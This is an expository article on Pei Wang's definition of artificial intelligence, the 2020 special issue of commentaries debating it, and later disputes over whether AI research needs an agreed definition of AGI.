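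This program would count as intelligent even if it ranked the messages badly. Wang uses "adaptation" for the attempt to learn from experience, whether or not it succeeds, because the future may be unlike the past. The sorting program never makes a mistake, but it has no intelligence by this definition. Many people will agree that the sorting program isn't intelligent, but it is odd that success makes so little difference, and some of the commentators thought so too.

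The boundary is also unclear for some systems. Wang says the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability". A spam filter that learned from a million messages and then stopped learning has a constant ability, so it counts as unintelligent, like the sorting program, even though it gained that ability by learning. Large language models are harder to classify. Developers usually fix a model's parameters after training, but the model can still pick up a new task from examples within a conversation. The definition does not specify how much has to change, or for how long, for this to count as adaptation.

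Wang offered NARS, a reasoning system he designed around his definition, as evidence that the definition is fruitful. NARS works on many tasks at once, divides its time among them according to priorities learned from experience, and may handle the same task differently the second time. This shows that the definition can guide a real project in some detail, but not that the project leads to intelligent machines. A definition's author is also bound to find it more fruitful than other people do.

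### The special issue

The journal used Wang's paper as a target article, which invited commentators criticise and its author defends. *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) contains the commentaries and Wang's response. It was the journal's February 2020 issue, published on 3 March, and ran to 100 pages. The issue was the journal's project rather than AGISI's, but Monett and Lewis edited it with Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University.

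The editors invited 110 experts. Of these, 42 declined and 48 did not answer, which left 20 contributions. The contributors included well-known researchers, but they were self-selected, like the survey's respondents. So the issue is a better guide to the arguments about Wang's definition than to how many experts accept it.

The editors invited 35 women, none of whom contributed. If women had been as likely to contribute as men, they would have written about six of the 20 contributions, and the probability of none contributing would have been less than one in a thousand. The reason isn't clear from these figures.

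### Amending the definition

The most favorable commentary came from Thórisson (2020), one of the editors. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, he considered Wang's definition the most important one to date. He thought it captured what sets intelligence apart, namely the ability to work out what to do in a new situation instead of running a ready-made program. He had co-written a paper with Wang the year before, so he was not a detached judge, but he gave his reasons at length.

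He objected that the word "adaptation" is too loose. Species adapt through evolution, and one could even say that sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He proposed adding that the adaptation is "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the system itself or someone else can place arbitrary limits on how it adapts. An intelligent agent can do the dishes without breaking them, or do them before noon, but nobody can give evolution such instructions.

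Wang had already excluded evolution by restricting adaptation to changes that occur within a single system's lifetime and depend on its own experience, so Thórisson's amendment is not needed for that. The amendment does add the ability to take on a goal and respect its limits, which a system could lack even if it learned constantly.

Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, wanted a larger change to the definition. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they agreed that coping with scarcity is a key sign of intelligence, but thought success at difficult tasks should count for more. To support this, they pointed to two kinds of agent that the definition might wrongly leave out.

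They called one the "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short. Their example was a bee, which finds its way by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of its own movements. Its navigation seems intelligent even though it rarely lacks what it needs. They called the other the "Fragile Genius" and gave the example of a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. They added that most of us are fragile geniuses, because we would struggle to find food or build shelter without the culture and technology around us.

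The composer is the weaker counterexample. He works with insufficient knowledge and resources whenever he composes, because no procedure guarantees a great symphony and his time is limited. He falls short only on openness, because he copes badly with everything other than composing.

The Resilient Expert is a harder case. Wang had written that insufficiency describes a system's overall situation, not each of its tasks, which deals with a bee that navigates easily but struggles elsewhere. Crosby and Shevlin anticipated this and asked readers to imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain. Wang's definition seems to imply that such an expert isn't intelligent. If it learned everything during its own lifetime, it was intelligent while it learned and stopped being so once it knew enough, which is a strange conclusion. Wang could reply that no real agent ever knows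 enough, since the world keeps changing. That is probably true and makes the case rare, but a definition with a sharp boundary should still classify such an expert sensibly.

Crosby and Shevlin also defended deep reinforcement learning, a branch of mainstream research in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Wang had argued that much of machine learning aims at optimal solutions, which a system short of knowledge and time can't guarantee. They replied that researchers in deep reinforcement learning often apply their methods where the assumptions behind the optimality proofs don't hold. Many of these researchers wanted learning that continues throughout a system's life, and so had much the same goal as Wang, though they were still far from reaching it.

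### Do resources belong in the definition?

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also contributed a commentary. He and Wang had long disagreed about whether a definition of intelligence should include resource limits. In a 2007 passage that Wang quotes, Legg and Marcus Hutter called adding such limits "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Their formal theory drops resource limits entirely in AIXI, an idealised agent with infinite computing power. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

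Wang answered in the target article that every intelligence test he knew of has a time limit, explicit or implicit, and that people do not usually think it intelligent to check every possibility and choose the best. He admired the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition and did not call it wrong, but he thought it matched common usage less well and was less fruitful.

The two sides disagree less about real machines than they seem to. A slow agent in a fast-moving world achieves fewer of its goals, so a measure of success already gives it a lower score, and in that sense a separate clause about resources is superfluous. They do disagree about ideal machines such as AIXI, which Legg and Hutter consider the most intelligent agent possible and Wang does not consider intelligent at all. Nobody can build AIXI, so this disagreement matters mainly for theory, where the question is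 whether researchers should start from a perfect agent and approximate it or start from scarce resources, as Wang did.

François Chollet, another commentator, had defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it as much as they like with unlimited training data. For example, a child who has played fifty games of chess may be a more efficient learner than a program that has played a billion, even if the program beats the child.

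This is close to Wang's position, and in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) grouped Chollet's view with his own rather than with Legg and Hutter's. But Chollet's definition also counts success, because a system that learns nothing useful from its experience has no efficiency to measure. It therefore avoids the odd case of the hospital program that always tries to adapt but never succeeds.

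### Goals and observers

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, preferred a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton (2020) started from McCarthy's view of intelligence as the "computational part" of being able to achieve goals in the world, and argued that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who uses a thermostat sees a device trying to keep the room warm, while someone who repairs it sees a mechanism without a goal. For Sutton, a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

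Sutton's account allows for degrees of intelligence and does not depend on resemblance to humans. It also means that a machine could lose its intelligence without changing, because engineers had come to understand it better. Wang's definition avoids this problem, since a thermostat that always reacts in the same way has no intelligence by his standard, whoever is looking at it. But Sutton's account explains why people who agree about how a machine works still disagree about whether it is intelligent, since they may find different descriptions of it useful.

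### Is intelligence one thing?

*Intelligence Is Not One Thing*, the contribution by the roboticist Alan Winfield, challenges the search for a single definition. He had earlier proposed, in *How Intelligent Is Your Intelligent Robot?* (2017), that a robot's intelligence combines four distinct kinds. Wang may not have replied to him. Monett and colleagues list most of the commentators alphabetically before Wang but place Winfield, Roger Schank and Aaron Sloman after him, which suggests that these three wrote separately from the main exchange.

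A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develops a similar view. It describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that any reduction of this ability to a single number would be arbitrary. On this view, a system could be outstanding overall and still fail at a task that looks easy.

Winfield's view is a stronger objection to a single scale of intelligence than to a single definition. People can agree on what a vehicle is without being able to say whether a boat is a better one than a bicycle. Wang allowed for something like this in 2022, when he noted that a property may allow comparisons between some pairs of things and not others. But if the kinds of intelligence have nothing in common, no single definition can cover them, even one without a scale. Wang claims that adaptation is the common element, which a pluralist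 would dispute.

Two other commentators questioned how much Wang had established. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined only intelligence, not AI as a field, and had really offered a theory of intelligence. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepted Wang's definition as "a" definition but not as "the" definition. Wang could easily accept Stone's point, since he had concluded in the target article that no working definition of AI is the correct one, though some are better than others, and had said there that he did not expect a consensus soon.

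The editors concluded that no consensus had emerged. Legg and Wang had disagreed for over a decade despite understanding each other's definitions well, which counts against AGISI's hope that clearer definitions would lead the field to agree.

### Does the field need an agreed definition?

Later work on AGI divides over AGISI's premise that the field needs an agreed definition.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues argue that the lack of a concrete definition obscures how far AI still is from human-level ability. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, and adapted human tests to give each AI system a percentage score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%. Such a score gives people something definite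 to argue about, which is what Monett and Lewis wanted. Wang would probably object to the tests, because he warned in the target article that developers can train a machine to do well on an IQ test while it remains unable to learn anything else.

The Google DeepMind framework that Legg co-wrote in 2026 includes a profile of ten cognitive faculties, which researchers can use without agreeing on a one-sentence definition of intelligence. This reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because researchers still have to agree that these are the right faculties.

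In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of colleagues reject the premise. They accept part of AGISI's diagnosis, since they think the vague term creates an illusion that researchers share a goal. But they want researchers to state more specific goals, pursue several of them, and give more people a say in choosing them. They think a successful definition of AGI could even do harm by making one group's goal look like the whole field's.

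The progress of AI since 2020 supports those who think researchers can work without agreeing on a definition, because the systems improved enormously while the dispute continued. But that progress doesn't settle whether the systems are now intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a 2026 *Nature* commentary that "by reasonable standards" current AI is already generally intelligent, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Some Daily Nous readers objected. More test results might settle part of that disagreement, but they would not settle which standards are reasonable.
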